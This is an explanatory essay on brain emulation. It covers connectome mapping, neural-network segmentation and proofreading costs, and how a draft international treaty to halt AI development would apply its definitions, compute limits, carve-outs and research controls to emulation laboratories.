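# Separating permitted brain emulation research from prohibited AI development

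## What brain emulation is, and why a halt on AI development has to deal with it

Brain emulation is the attempt to build a computer model that reproduces the internal workings of a brain. Researchers map the brain's cells and the connections between them, write equations for how the cells act on one another, and run the result on a computer. So far they have built basic versions for worms, larval fish and fruit flies, but nobody has emulated a mouse or human brain. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) estimates that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation.

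A halt would be a binding agreement or law that stops the development of more capable AI. It would have to address brain emulation because emulation researchers use many of the same methods as AI developers, and some of them hope to copy the human brain, the best example of general intelligence there is. Forbidding all of their work would also forbid a good deal of ordinary neuroscience. But if all of it were exempt, AI developers might continue their work by calling it emulation. The obvious compromise is a carve-out, a written exception for work that the halt would otherwise forbid, and its wording depends on what emulation is.

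### Emulation and simulation

The modern idea of brain emulation comes from a 2008 roadmap by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. According to the entry *Whole Brain Emulation* on the online forum LessWrong, they concluded that a human emulation would be possible before mid-century if technology kept improving at the same rate and there was enough funding. Zanichelli and colleagues still use the roadmap's central distinction between simulation and emulation. A simulation only has to give the same outputs as the brain for the same inputs, while an emulation must do so through the same internal chain of causes, at a chosen level of biophysical detail.

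Their example is a language model trained on somebody's diary. It may imitate the diarist's style and opinions very well. But if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will most likely make one up, because a diary holds far too little information to determine the state of the brain behind it. An emulation of the diarist would either recall the memory or report that there was none. By this definition, today's chatbots are de novo AI rather than emulations, however human they sound, because engineers designed and trained them instead of copying them from a particular brain.

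The phrase "a chosen level" is open to interpretation. Zanichelli and colleagues grade models on seven scales, including how accurate the wiring is, what share of the neurons the model includes and whether its connections can change. They call a model "whole brain" if it has at least 90% of the neurons. They judge fidelity separately, so a model can qualify as an emulation and still be a poor one. Schons argues in *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026) that any viable emulation must include the changes in wiring through which a brain learns. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* (2026) reports finding no such requirement in the 2025 report's minimum standard. One researcher told MIT's McGovern Institute that scientists have no consensus on what "good enough" means.

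A model can have as many neurons as a human brain without being an emulation of one. In 2024 a team at Fudan University in China ran a model with 86 billion neurons, about the number in a human brain, on 14,000 GPUs, a type of chip also used to train AI. It simulated about five minutes of brain activity at 1/120th of real speed. But the wiring was largely guesswork. Schons explains that the team extrapolated it from an MRI scan far too coarse to show a single cell, and gave each neuron about 600 synapses, a fifth to a tenth of the real number.

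### From tissue to a running model

Researchers must first record neurons firing in a living animal, either through implanted electrodes or by engineering the cells to glow when active and filming them under a microscope. Electrodes detect individual spikes, the brief electrical pulses by which neurons signal, but they reach a few thousand cells at most. Filming covers up to a million cells in a mouse's cortex but is too slow to detect every spike. No one has yet recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once with single-cell precision. Even in *C. elegans*, a worm with about 300 neurons, the best recordings cover roughly half.

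The next step is to map the brain's structure, which destroys the brain. Technicians fix the tissue chemically, cut it into sections tens of nanometres thick and photograph each one with an electron microscope, which is sharp enough to show single synapses, the junctions where neurons pass signals. A newer method, expansion microscopy, uses an absorbent polymer to swell the tissue about twentyfold, so that ordinary light microscopes can show synapses too. It also lets researchers stain particular proteins, whereas electron microscopes show the tissue's shape but very little of its chemistry.

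Software then identifies which pixels in the stack of images belong to which neuron, a step called segmentation. The best software for this is a trained neural network, so emulation depends on deep learning well before anyone has a brain model to run. People have to find and correct the places where the software has split one neuron into pieces or fused two into one. Schons estimates that this takes 20 to 30 minutes for a fly neuron and 40 hours or more for a mouse neuron, though newer tools are sharply reducing the time.

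The corrected result is a connectome, a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses that join them. Complete connectomes exist for the worm and the fruit fly. The largest dense map of mouse brain tissue covers a cubic millimetre of visual cortex and includes about 120,000 of the brain's roughly 70 million neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues count 104 fully checked neurons in a piece of human cortex of about the same size.

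A connectome does nothing by itself. Modellers have to give every neuron and synapse a rule, and one of the simplest is the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, which tracks a single quantity, the voltage V across the cell's membrane:

τ dV/dt = −(V − V_rest) + R·I

Incoming current I raises the voltage, and R determines how strongly the cell responds to that current. Without input, the voltage leaks back towards its resting value, V_rest, and τ determines how quickly. When V reaches a threshold, the neuron fires, passes a signal to its neighbours and resets. More detailed models simulate the ion channels in the membrane, or divide each neuron into compartments with their own voltages.

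τ, R, the threshold and the strength of each synapse are parameters, numbers that the equations need and do not supply. Researchers can read some of them from tissue: in one part of the mouse cortex, for instance, the size of a synapse is a good guide to its strength. These are measured parameters. The rest are fitted parameters, which an algorithm adjusts until the model performs as wanted, usually by matching the recordings from living animals.

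Machine-learning engineers call this kind of adjustment training. Usually, an algorithm runs the model, measures how far the output is from the target, calculates which way to adjust each parameter to reduce the error, and repeats these steps many times. Training sets nearly all of a chatbot's parameters but only some of an emulation's, and critics object that every gap a team fills by training makes the emulation less of a copy. Both kinds of model have many parameters. Schons allows 100 to 10,000 for a fairly simple model neuron. At 10,000 per neuron, a mouse brain would need about a trillion parameters, roughly as many as the largest AI models of late 2025, and a human brain would need about a thousand times more.

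The computer runs the model by calculating each neuron's next state from its inputs, in repeated steps of a fraction of a millisecond. Researchers compare the simulated activity with recordings they did not use to fit the model. They can also connect the model to a virtual body and see whether it moves as the animal did. If the results do not match, they look for better data or a better equation.

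A FLOP is a floating-point operation, such as one addition or multiplication. In AI policy, it is usually the unit for the total computation used to train a model. An emulation needs a lot of computation just to run, even before any training. Schons estimates that a human brain emulated with the simplest model neurons would need about 10^19 FLOP per second, or about 3.6 × 10^22 FLOP for one hour at natural speed.

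Most current brain models leave out plasticity, the changes in synapses and neurons through which a brain learns. Engineers normally train an AI model and then use it with its parameters fixed, but a brain keeps changing as it works. Some synapses strengthen or weaken for a few seconds, others change over minutes or hours, and over days and weeks new ones grow and old ones disappear. These changes are hard to measure because imaging at synaptic resolution destroys the tissue, so each synapse can be imaged only once. A model without plasticity is a frozen emulation, which can react but cannot form lasting memories. In the LessWrong memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, djbinder (2026) expects such a model to behave plausibly for only seconds or minutes.

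### Does emulation research feed AI?

The missing learning rules may also be the part of the brain that AI developers would most want, and much of the dispute is about who would get them and when.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who draws heavily on neuroscience, argued in 2023 that mapping brains is a good idea even for people who worry about AI. In his theory, the cortex and a few other regions run large, general learning algorithms, while the hypothalamus and brainstem hold the innate drives, including whatever makes people care about one another. A wiring map of the cortex is like a file of trained parameters, because it shows what a brain has learned and only indirectly how. The hypothalamus consists of many small special-purpose circuits, so a map of it should reveal much more about how it works. That should help safety researchers understand how to give a machine decent motives.

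Byrnes is far less hopeful about emulation itself. He expects that anyone who understands a brain well enough to emulate it will already know enough to build brain-like AI, and that somebody will build that AI before anyone emulates a brain. He thinks the two might arrive at about the same time if a complete human connectome were already available.

This position requires that the learning rule be separable from the learned content, and that the wiring reveal little about the rule. A defender of connectomics also argues, in the comments under *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, that laboratories have already published thousands of studies of the cortex, so a whole-brain map would add little that AI developers could not already find in the literature. That seems fair for one more map of the cortex, but the argument is weaker for maps that also record the chemistry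 of each synapse, which is where the field is heading.

The post itself makes a much broader argument, that partial emulations will exist long before a whole human emulation does, because some parts of a brain are far easier to measure and copy than others. A partial emulation is a model of some part or function of a brain, and the good ones will contain some of what makes human brains so capable. AI developers can then use them. For example, while one team works its way up from mouse to human, somebody else could take the emulated mouse cortex, multiply its size and train it as an AI. On this view, a finished human emulation might do a great deal of good, but a programme that solves between 5% and 95% of the problem does harm, and most programmes will end up in that range.

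The author, who disclaims expertise in neuroscience, has the impression that few ideas have passed from brain science into AI so far, and attributes this to how little brain science has achieved. That may be right, but it leaves the prediction with few past cases to support it. The definition of a partial emulation is also very wide. It includes an accurate long-term model of a single neuron, and even the methods and tools for making one, so it is nearly true by definition that every route to a whole emulation passes through partial ones. Evidence is needed for the claim that the early ones would be useful to an AI company.

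One commenter doubts that they would, since engineers can already read every activation inside a language model and still have no theory of how it thinks. A copied brain might be just as opaque. The mouse example partly answers this doubt, because people can enlarge and train a network without understanding it. The defender of connectomics considers copying without understanding hopeless anyway, arguing that the fastest modern computer cannot run the 1972 game *Pong* in real time if it has to simulate an old chip transistor by transistor.

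The author and the defender still agree that a project aiming at a full human emulation would probably do harm. They disagree about mapping on its own, which the author is openly unsure about, and about how much acceleration of AI to accept in return for progress on making it safe.

djbinder thinks both the hopes and the fears are too large. The memo puts human emulation after artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning roughly AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. Schons's own optimistic date for a first human emulation is the late 2040s, with an error of 20 to 50 years, and that would be a generic brain with nobody's memories in it. Each emulation would occupy 10,000 to 40,000 high-end AI chips and cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour, so it could never compete with purpose-built AI. The best case for paying for the research is a world in which a halt gives the technology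 time to mature. As for the danger, djbinder estimates that an extra $100 million for emulation would bring advanced AI forward by about a day. Neuroscience contributes little to AI progress, and emulation is a small part of neuroscience.

That last figure, however, assumes there is no halt. It estimates how much a little more brain research would add, given the pace of the AI companies. A halt would change that comparison, because emulation would be one of the few lawful ways left to work on machine intelligence, and people and money could move into it. A halt would give emulation time to become useful, but it would also make the by-products of emulation research more valuable.

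The same disagreement appears in the comments under the 2026 post. One commenter argued that if governments ban AI research, leaks to AI companies stop mattering and emulation becomes the safest thing to fund. The author replied, "But WBE [whole brain emulation] research is AGI research." The author thought it would be a covert search for new AI algorithms and would gradually weaken the ban from within.

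If Byrnes is right, a halt could leave mapping alone and concentrate on restricting research into how the cortex learns. If the critic is right, the exemption would have to be much narrower, and some findings might have to stay unpublished. Neither has much evidence yet, so a government drafting a halt would have to decide, for each kind of work, whether the law permits scanning the tissue, fitting the model, running it or only some of these. It would also have to work out how anyone could tell the permitted work from AI development under the same name. Good intentions are a poor guide, because the defender of connectomics describes researchers who sincerely believe they are making AI safer but who, in the commenter's judgement, are only making it more capable. The government would also have to decide who does the checking, since inspectors would need enough access and enough knowledge of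 both fields to recognise what they were looking at.

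## A draft treaty to halt AI, and what its wording does to brain research

No government has adopted a halt, but campaigners and researchers have drafted several proposals for one. One of the most detailed is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley, California. It has fifteen articles, with notes on each. The team defines artificial superintelligence (ASI) as AI that is substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, and believes that building it with present methods could lead to human extinction. They describe the numbers in the agreement as guesses for negotiators to revise, and concede that the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist.

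The draft agreement does not mention brain emulation, so an emulation laboratory would have to work out its legal position from the general wording, starting with the definitions.

### Whether an emulation counts as AI

Article II defines AI as a computer system whose tasks require "cognition, planning, learning, or taking actions in physical, social or cyber domains", so any one of these is enough. An emulation with plasticity meets the definition because it learns. An emulated fly without plasticity still takes actions if it walks around a simulated world, which is presumably a cyber domain. The model most likely to fall outside the definition is one that only reproduces recorded brain activity and controls nothing. A laboratory could argue that such a model describes a brain performing a task and performs none itself.

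Scher and colleagues adapted the definition from a US Senate bill on AI whistleblowers, and in their notes they describe it as "possibly too broad". They would like to exclude obviously safe programs such as spellcheckers and image recognition, which would help laboratories that use neural networks for segmentation. But they do not want to limit the definition to machine learning, because developers might then switch to another kind of AI and continue towards superintelligence. Emulation could be such a route, so a request to exclude it entirely would conflict with the main reason for the broad wording.

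The treaty defines a training run just as broadly, as any computation that optimizes an AI's parameters, whether by gradient-based methods, the usual way to train a neural network, or by "other search/learning methods". Anything that specifies how information passes through a neural network counts as a parameter, and the strength of a synapse does this. Fitting a brain model to recordings is therefore a training run, but entering values measured in tissue is not, because no algorithm is optimizing them. A laboratory that measured every parameter would never conduct a training run, however large its model, but no laboratory can do that today.

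Plasticity makes this harder, because an emulation that learns will change its own synapses as it runs, and the definition is unclear about whether this "optimizes" them. A synapse that strengthens because two neurons fired together is following a local rule, which may have no target an engineer could identify. But the definition expressly includes learning methods. If officials decided that these include a brain's own learning, running the emulation would count as training it.

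### The limits on training

Article IV sorts training runs by the total computation they use. Anyone may train a model with less than 10^22 FLOP without telling the authorities. Runs from 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP require an advance report and official approval, and runs above 10^24 are illegal. A lower ceiling of 10^23 applies to post-training (further training of a model after its initial training) and to any training of a model that existed before the treaty took effect. The drafters want to stop people from greatly improving powerful models that are already public, but the wording would also cover a team that keeps refitting an old brain model to new recordings.

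Scher and colleagues calculate that sixteen Nvidia H100 chips would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement compares a cluster of that size to one at a well-funded university laboratory. The upper limit is slightly below what AI companies were already using in 2025. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, for example, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP.

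If running a plastic emulation counts as training, an emulated human brain would reach the treaty's limits quickly. Schons estimated that a human brain made of the simplest model neurons would need 10^19 FLOP per second. At that rate, an emulation would need official approval to run for more than 17 minutes and would become illegal after about 28 hours, or in under three hours if officials treated its experiences as post-training. A mouse has roughly a thousandth as many neurons. If the computation shrinks in proportion, an emulated mouse could run for about two weeks without approval and for nearly four years before it broke the ban, which is longer than most mice live. A frozen emulation of either brain could run indefinitely because it never updates a parameter.

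The treaty's reporting rules could also miss a large brain model built in pieces. A team may fit thousands of neurons, or several brain regions, one at a time and join them afterwards. Article II has no rule for adding separate runs together, so a team could in principle build a large model from many small runs without having to report any of them. Article VIII restricts training methods designed to evade the limits, but a laboratory could reply that neuroscientists have always worked piece by piece.

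To get approval for a run between the limits, the laboratory must hand over its training code, give officials supervised access to all of its data and estimate the total computation. The data might include recordings from patients, so the notes call for protection of health information. Inspectors from both the United States and China must be at the facility and approve the run in writing before it starts, and either country's inspectors can refuse or demand changes. Officials also approve in advance a set of small modifications that the laboratory may make during the run. This suits an AI company repeating a known method better than a research group that expects to have to correct its neuron equation partway through.

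The draft also limits runs above 10^22 FLOP to techniques on an official whitelist, which it does not supply. The whitelist is meant partly to expose cheating, since an unfamiliar method in a training run is evidence of forbidden research. But a brain-modelling team's main scientific result may well be a new way of fitting neurons, so its ordinary work could produce the same evidence.

Even a laboratory that trains nothing could come under supervision because of its hardware. The treaty requires owners to keep any cluster more powerful than sixteen H100s in a declared facility, where Article VII allows inspectors to check how it is used. A human emulation at natural speed would need more than 600 times that much computing power. A mouse emulation might stay within the limit on computing power but exceed the memory limit of 1,280 gigabytes. At the top of Schons's range, a mouse brain needs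 about a trillion parameters, which would take up about 2,000 gigabytes at two bytes each.

Under Article II, officials must assume that anyone who exceeds the limits without authorization is trying to build superintelligence, so a laboratory could not defend itself by pointing to its scientific purpose. It could then face action under Article XII, which allows countries to respond to attempts to build superintelligence, first with measures such as sanctions and, as a last resort, with cyberattacks or military force.

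### Who can grant a carve-out

Paragraph 4 of Article IV allows exceptions to the limits for medical technology, self-driving vehicles, safety evaluations and any other activity that an official called the Director-General considers safe. An exception can permit supervised training above 10^24 FLOP, or create a presumption that officials will approve runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP.

An emulation laboratory would most obviously claim to be developing medical technology. Its claim would be good if it modelled one patient's epileptic tissue to plan an operation, but weaker if it modelled a healthy brain because the model might someday help to explain disease. MIRI describes the provision as covering "narrow safety or medical purposes", although the paragraph itself does not use the word "narrow". The laboratory could also ask the Director-General to deem emulation itself safe. It would then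 have to win the argument between Byrnes and the critics over whether brain research gives AI developers anything useful.

The Director-General runs the Coalition Technical Body, the treaty's expert staff. An Executive Council oversees it and at first has only two members, the United States and China. The Council appoints the Director-General for four years and can recall them. Each member can veto any decision of the technical body, so a British or Japanese emulation project would depend on the consent of two foreign governments. Either might refuse for reasons unrelated to safety, for instance because it believed the other country led in brain mapping. Any country that later joined the Council would also have a veto.

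A carve-out relaxes the limits on computation, but the whitelist still applies to every run above 10^22 FLOP, with no exception for runs that have a carve-out. Nothing in paragraph 4 overrides the separate restrictions on research in Article VIII, either.

### Which research the treaty restricts

Scher and colleagues restrict research as well as training because developers keep reducing the computation needed to reach a given level of AI ability, by two-thirds a year according to an estimate they cite. If that continued, the limits in Article IV would soon permit dangerous models. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) reports that developers made about half of the algorithmic innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with less than about 10^21 FLOP, a tenth of the reporting threshold. A small emulation laboratory therefore could not expect officials to ignore it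 just because its computers were modest.

Article VIII restricts research that would "materially advance toward ASI" or make the treaty harder to verify. Its examples include methods that would make general-purpose AI significantly more capable or dramatically cheaper to develop. They also include better AI chips, including hardware that people could repurpose for AI. That might cover a chip designed to run brain models faster, which anyone hoping to emulate a human brain will probably want.

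The same article permits and encourages research on specific applications, such as scientific discovery and medical diagnosis, provided that it does not advance general cognitive capabilities. Models of how flies detect motion or of a diseased piece of cortex fit this easily. An emulation of a whole human brain does not, because a human brain has no specific application. A lawyer defending such an emulation could still argue that a copy of an ordinary person has only ordinary human ability, and so falls short of superintelligence, which Article II defines as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. I expect an official would answer that Article I also forbids steps that materially advance towards superintelligence, and that a general intelligence running on a computer looks like such a step.

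The hardest case is research into how the brain learns. According to the notes on Article VIII, people learn from far less data than modern AI does, which implies that much more efficient algorithms remain to be found. A neuroscientist who worked out the cortex's learning rule might have found one. The article would then restrict the work because it offered a dramatic saving in computation, even if the neuroscientist had only wanted to understand memory.

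The technical body's Research Controls division sorts restricted research into controlled research, which may continue if governments monitor it and open it to review, and prohibited research, which must stop. The ban on prohibited research also covers funding, hosting, supervising, teaching and publishing it, so the classification matters a great deal to a university. The draft has no rule for work that the division has yet to classify.

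Brain science comes up by name only once, in the notes. Scher and colleagues list connectomics and brain-inspired AI, along with genetic algorithms and old-fashioned rule-based AI, as paradigms that the treaty might restrict later if they seemed likely to lead to superintelligence. They worry that alternatives to deep learning would probably need far less computation, so limits on chips and training would not stop them. This is more plausible for brain-inspired AI than for emulation, which needs a lot of computation. Connectomics is a way of mapping tissue, so it is odd to find it in a list of ways to build AI. The list suggests that the drafters were thinking about what others might do with the maps, which also worries critics of emulation research.

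### The earlier version, and other proposals

An earlier version of the treaty, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, is on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. This earlier draft defines AI and a training run the same way, so it would cover an emulation just as easily. The two versions differ in their research rules and in who makes the decisions.

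| | Draft agreement | Website version |
|---|---|---|
| Training limits | 10^22, 10^23 and 10^24 FLOP | The same |
| Techniques allowed above 10^22 FLOP | Only those on the whitelist | No whitelist |
| Approval between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | Written approval from US and Chinese inspectors | Silence for 30 days counts as approval, unless officials extend the period |
| Carve-outs | Technical body decides; any Council member can veto | Two-thirds vote of a 15-member Council |
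| AI paradigms beyond machine learning | Restricted if the research would materially advance towards ASI | Restricted in every case |
| Research on specific applications | Permitted if it does not advance general capabilities | No exemption in Article VIII |

Article VIII of the draft treaty from *If Anyone Builds It* lists all research into "paradigms beyond machine learning" as restricted, whether or not the work brings superintelligence closer. Officials could still class such research as controlled and let it continue under monitoring. A brain model whose parameters come mostly from training would escape this clause, because it is arguably machine learning. The clause would restrict a model built entirely from measurements, if that model counts as AI at all. The project that copied a brain most faithfully would therefore face the stricter research rule, even though it would have no training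 run to report.

The procedures in the website version, If Anyone Builds It's *Article IV*, are more favorable to laboratories. No single country can block a carve-out, and a laboratory can appeal through its government to the agency's head or the Council if officials take too long over a training run. The November draft has narrower research rules but gives Washington and Beijing a veto each. That draft is clearly better for a laboratory studying flies, but one that needed a very large training run might prefer the website version, under which it would deal with fifteen governments.

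Other proposals put less weight on research. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, by Andrea Miotti and a co-author, has a worldwide limit on computation as its main provision. By itself, such a cap would not restrict connectomics, and it would affect brain models only once they became very large. It also would not stop AI companies from using connectomics findings. In July 2026, according to IFP, over 1,300 employees of leading AI companies called on the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research, in which AI systems do the work of AI developers. Their request falls well short of a halt and concerns a different activity from brain emulation.

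### What officials would have to decide

Under the November draft, a laboratory could keep slicing, imaging and mapping brains when the treaty took effect, because none of this is a training run. The notes describe limits on connectomics as a possibility for later. The laboratory could also fit models using less than 10^22 FLOP to answer a particular scientific question, and run them without plasticity. It could not fit a model using more than 10^24 FLOP unless it had a carve-out, or pursue any work that officials had classed as prohibited.

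Most of what would make emulation valuable lies between these. The text does not settle whether a brain's own learning is training, whether a whole human brain can ever count as a specific application, or how much a discovery about learning must help AI before it becomes restricted. The Research Controls division, to which every member country sends a representative, would have to decide these questions. It can interpret the categories of restricted research, change them, and respond to requests from researchers, so a laboratory could ask for a ruling before buying any equipment. But Article VIII sets no deadline for a reply, and only governments can use the treaty's dispute procedure.

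A favourable ruling might not last either, because the Director-General can change the boundaries of restricted research immediately if waiting would pose a security risk. The change lasts thirty days unless the Council extends it. A striking result from one laboratory could therefore lead to immediate restrictions on a whole field's previously lawful work. The ordinary procedure for changing the rules is less clear. Article VIII refers to a process in Article III, but Article III does not list Article VIII among the articles whose definitions the technical body may propose to change. The omission is probably a mistake, since the website version includes Article VIII, but lawyers on either side could cite it in a dispute.

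Scher's 2026 paper on verification deliberately leaves open which research a halt should ban, so it does not fill these gaps. It does suggest that penalties could include prison. In an earlier talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (2025), Scher called checking compliance with a research ban one of the plan's weak points. That weakness would also affect emulation laboratories, since officials who cannot easily tell permitted work from prohibited work have a reason to restrict both.

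## Neural networks that trace neurons in images of brain tissue

The draft agreement would let laboratories keep slicing and photographing brains, but the photographs are of little use until the cells in them have been traced. Trained neural networks now do most of that tracing, so a halt on training them would also stop most brain mapping, even if the agreement contained no rule against it.

Segmentation should be one of the easier activities to permit, because the network does one job and outputs a map. The case for exempting it depends on how much computation it takes and whether the methods would help build other kinds of AI.

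### Why mapping needs deep learning

Electron microscope images of brain tissue are grey and crowded. An axon, the fibre that carries a neuron's signals to other cells, can be thinner than a ten-thousandth of a millimetre and pass through thousands of sections. A single mistake in tracing it cuts off everything beyond that point or attaches it to the wrong cell. Mapping the worm's 300 or so neurons by hand took researchers a decade. A cubic millimetre of tissue produces over 1,000 terabytes of images, according to *Improving Connectomics by an Order of Magnitude* (Jain and Januszewski, 2018). *From Pixels to Minds* (Jain and Lichtman, 2026) calls manual analysis of today's datasets "an insurmountable bottleneck" and says that computers gave little help until deep learning arrived.

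The first deep-learning systems worked in stages. A neural network marked the boundaries between cells, and separate software then grouped the pixels inside each boundary. Januszewski, Maitin-Shepard and colleagues explained in *Flood-Filling Networks* (2016) that this approach is weak because training improves the boundaries without accounting for how the later stages will use them. A gap of only a few pixels in a boundary can make the software merge two neurons into one.

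### How a flood-filling network works

Januszewski and colleagues, most of them at Google, replaced the stages with one network that traces one neuron at a time. The program first uses a simple filter to find sharp changes in brightness, which are probably membranes. It then picks the voxel (a three-dimensional pixel) farthest from them as its starting point, or seed, so that it starts well inside a cell.

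The network then receives two blocks of data, each 33 × 33 × 17 voxels, or about a third of a micrometre across. One is the raw image around the seed, and the other is a mask that gives the probability that each voxel belongs to the neuron. The mask starts at 0.95 at the seed and 0.05 everywhere else. The network predicts a fuller mask, and the program copies it onto a canvas that covers the whole image.

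To decide where to move next, the program checks the six sides of a smaller box around the seed and finds the voxel with the highest probability on each side. It adds any of these voxels with a probability of at least 0.9 to a queue of new positions. The program then moves to the first position in the queue, runs the network again with the current mask, and repeats the process, keeping a list of visited positions so that it does not return to them. When the queue is empty, the program gives every voxel at or above 0.9 the same label and starts again from another seed.

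Merges, which fuse two neurons, take people longer to repair than splits, so the designers biased the program towards splits. They did this by letting later passes lower, but not raise, a voxel's probability once it has fallen below 0.5. A further step, agglomeration, scores each pair of neighbouring fragments on whether they belong together. The software joins the pairs with high scores and leaves doubtful ones to people.

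To train the network, engineers run the same procedure on blocks of tissue that people have already labelled. After each move they calculate the error that training has to reduce, called the loss:

loss = −Σ [mᵢ log vᵢ + (1 − mᵢ) log(1 − vᵢ)]

Here vᵢ is the predicted probability for voxel i, and mᵢ is the correct value, 0.95 inside the neuron and 0.05 outside. Januszewski and colleagues had 33 labelled blocks from the brain of a zebra finch, a songbird. The blocks held about 130 million voxels, less than 0.03% of the dataset. Tracing a new neuron after training changes the mask and the canvas but not the network itself, which matters for a law that regulates training.

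### What people still had to do for the male fly

In September 2026 the journal *Cell* published the connectome of a male fruit fly's entire central nervous system, the largest finished brain map so far by number of neurons. Google and the Janelia Research Campus, a biology institute in Virginia, produced it with other laboratories through a ten-year partnership. The preprint, *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome* (Berg, Beckett and colleagues, 2025), reports 166,691 neurons.

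The team cut the nervous system into 66 slabs, each 20 micrometres thick, and photographed them with seven electron microscopes over 13 months. The resulting image had 160 trillion voxels. Flood-filling networks divided it into roughly 90 million fragments, and other networks detected 312 million synaptic connections. Then 29 proofreaders spent three years correcting the errors. Berg and colleagues estimate that this took 44 person-years. That is about half an hour per neuron, close to the top of Schons's range for flies.

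The proofreaders started by attaching stray cell bodies to their fibres. They then cut apart the serious false merges and traced the main branches of each neuron until they could see no obvious breaks. Next, they attached smaller fragments in two ways. In focused merging, the software shows a proofreader two neighbouring fragments, and the proofreader decides whether they belong together. In orphan linking, the software shows a single loose fragment, and the proofreader finds where it belongs. This is slower, at about 200 tasks a day. Finally, people compared whole neurons with others of the same type, since an error often makes a cell look different from the others.

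*Autoproof* (Huang, Katz and colleagues, 2025) used 40,000 of proofreaders' yes-or-no decisions on proposed merges to train a network to make the same decisions. In a test on 20,000 other decisions, only one proposed merge in five was correct. Proofreaders could have found 90% of the correct merges with 20% of the effort by looking first at the proposals the network scored highest. The team then applied the network to about a million loose fragments that nobody had examined. It accepted 200,000 merges without individual human checks, at an estimated error rate below 3%.

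Huang and colleagues estimate that this was equivalent to four person-years of work. People did another 44, so software did about a twelfth of the proofreading, as well as nearly all the original tracing. The saving is useful but small, partly because the network dealt with fragments that people would have skipped as too minor.

Even this finished map has large gaps. The team identified nearly every neuron, but 84.6 million fragments, most of them tiny, remain unattached. Only 40.1% of the detected connections have an identified neuron at both ends. These number about 125 million, which is the total that *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) gives for the map. Anyone who wants to emulate a fly rather than study its main circuits would have good reason to keep improving the software. A rule that preserved existing models but forbade new ones would therefore hinder emulation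 research.

### From a fly to a mouse

The cost would be much higher for a mouse. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, estimated that a mouse connectome would take up to 17 years. According to Schons, it estimated that imaging would cost $200–300 million, with 20 electron microscopes running continuously for about five years, and that human proofreading would cost a further $7–21 billion. Balwit reports in *Barcoding Brains* that proofreading accounted for about 95% of the cost of the female fly brain connectome finished in 2024.

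The biggest change since then has been in software. In May 2025 Google released PATHFINDER, which proposes ways to join fragments and then evaluates whether the resulting shape is plausible for a neuron. Its developers tested it on axons in mouse cortex and estimate that it makes proofreading up to 84 times faster than earlier forecasts for a whole mouse brain. Celii, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *NEURD offers automated proofreading and feature extraction for connectomics*, instead corrected merges with rules based on what anatomists know about neuron shapes.

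Laboratories have also found ways to make the images easier to read. *Light-microscopy-based connectomic reconstruction of mammalian brain tissue* (Tavakoli, Lyudchik and colleagues, 2025) describes how expansion microscopy can be used to trace neurons and their synapses without an electron microscope. The non-profit E11 Bio is developing barcodes for neurons. Harmless viruses cause each cell to make a random mix of protein tags, which researchers stain in different colours. Two pieces of the same neuron can then be matched by colour, even where the fibre between them is hard to follow. The method allows more than 100,000 colour combinations, which is far fewer than a mouse's 70 million neurons but should be enough to distinguish most neighbours.

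Schons and E11 Bio now project a complete mouse connectome in five years for $100 million. This looks optimistic. If PATHFINDER achieved its full 84-fold gain across the whole brain, Wellcome's proofreading estimate would fall to between $83 million and $250 million, which would use up most or all of the budget even without the cost of microscopes. The projection therefore depends on barcodes or better software saving much more labour, and Balwit writes that nobody yet knows how much barcodes will save.

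### How much computation segmentation uses

Januszewski and colleagues trained their flood-filling network on 32 Nvidia K40 chips and stopped when its accuracy stopped improving. Nvidia rated the K40 at about 4.3 × 10^12 FLOP per second. Suppose, generously, that all 32 ran at full speed for a month, or 2.6 million seconds:

32 × 4.3 × 10^12 × 2.6 × 10^6 ≈ 3.6 × 10^20 FLOP

That is less than 4% of 10^22 FLOP, the level at which the draft agreement first requires a report. The same chips would need more than two years to reach that level. Another of the fly project's networks, which predicts the chemical that each synapse releases, was trained on 3.2 million small image blocks. Even at a trillion FLOP per block, the total would be only 3.2 × 10^18 FLOP. A laboratory could therefore train either network without a carve-out.

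Running the trained network takes far more computation than training it. *Consistent Recurrent Neural Networks for 3D Neuron Segmentation* (2021) puts one flood-filling run on the songbird images at 41 exaFLOP (4.1 × 10^19 FLOP). Those images cover about a thousandth of a cubic millimetre. A mouse brain is about 500 cubic millimetres, 500,000 times as much, so a single pass over it would take about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. Scaling by data instead gives about 4 × 10^25 FLOP, since Wellcome expected images of a mouse brain to fill 500 petabytes. Newer networks may well need less computation, but even a hundredfold reduction would leave the total hundreds of times above the training estimate. The difference was already visible in 2019, when Google needed thousands of its specialised AI chips to trace a single fly brain, according to *An Interactive, Automated 3D Reconstruction of a Fly Brain*.

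A training run of that size would be illegal under the draft agreement. The limits do not cover inference, which means running a model without changing its parameters, so a finished network could still be applied to new images. But the project would need enough hardware to bring in inspectors. At the rate the drafters assume, sixteen H100 chips would take nearly forty years to trace a mouse brain, and finishing in one year would take more than 600. In the same year, those chips could instead train an AI model with several times the computation used to train DeepSeek-V3. Inspectors at a mouse-mapping project should therefore focus more on what else the cluster is running than on the segmentation network.

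### Whether the methods carry over

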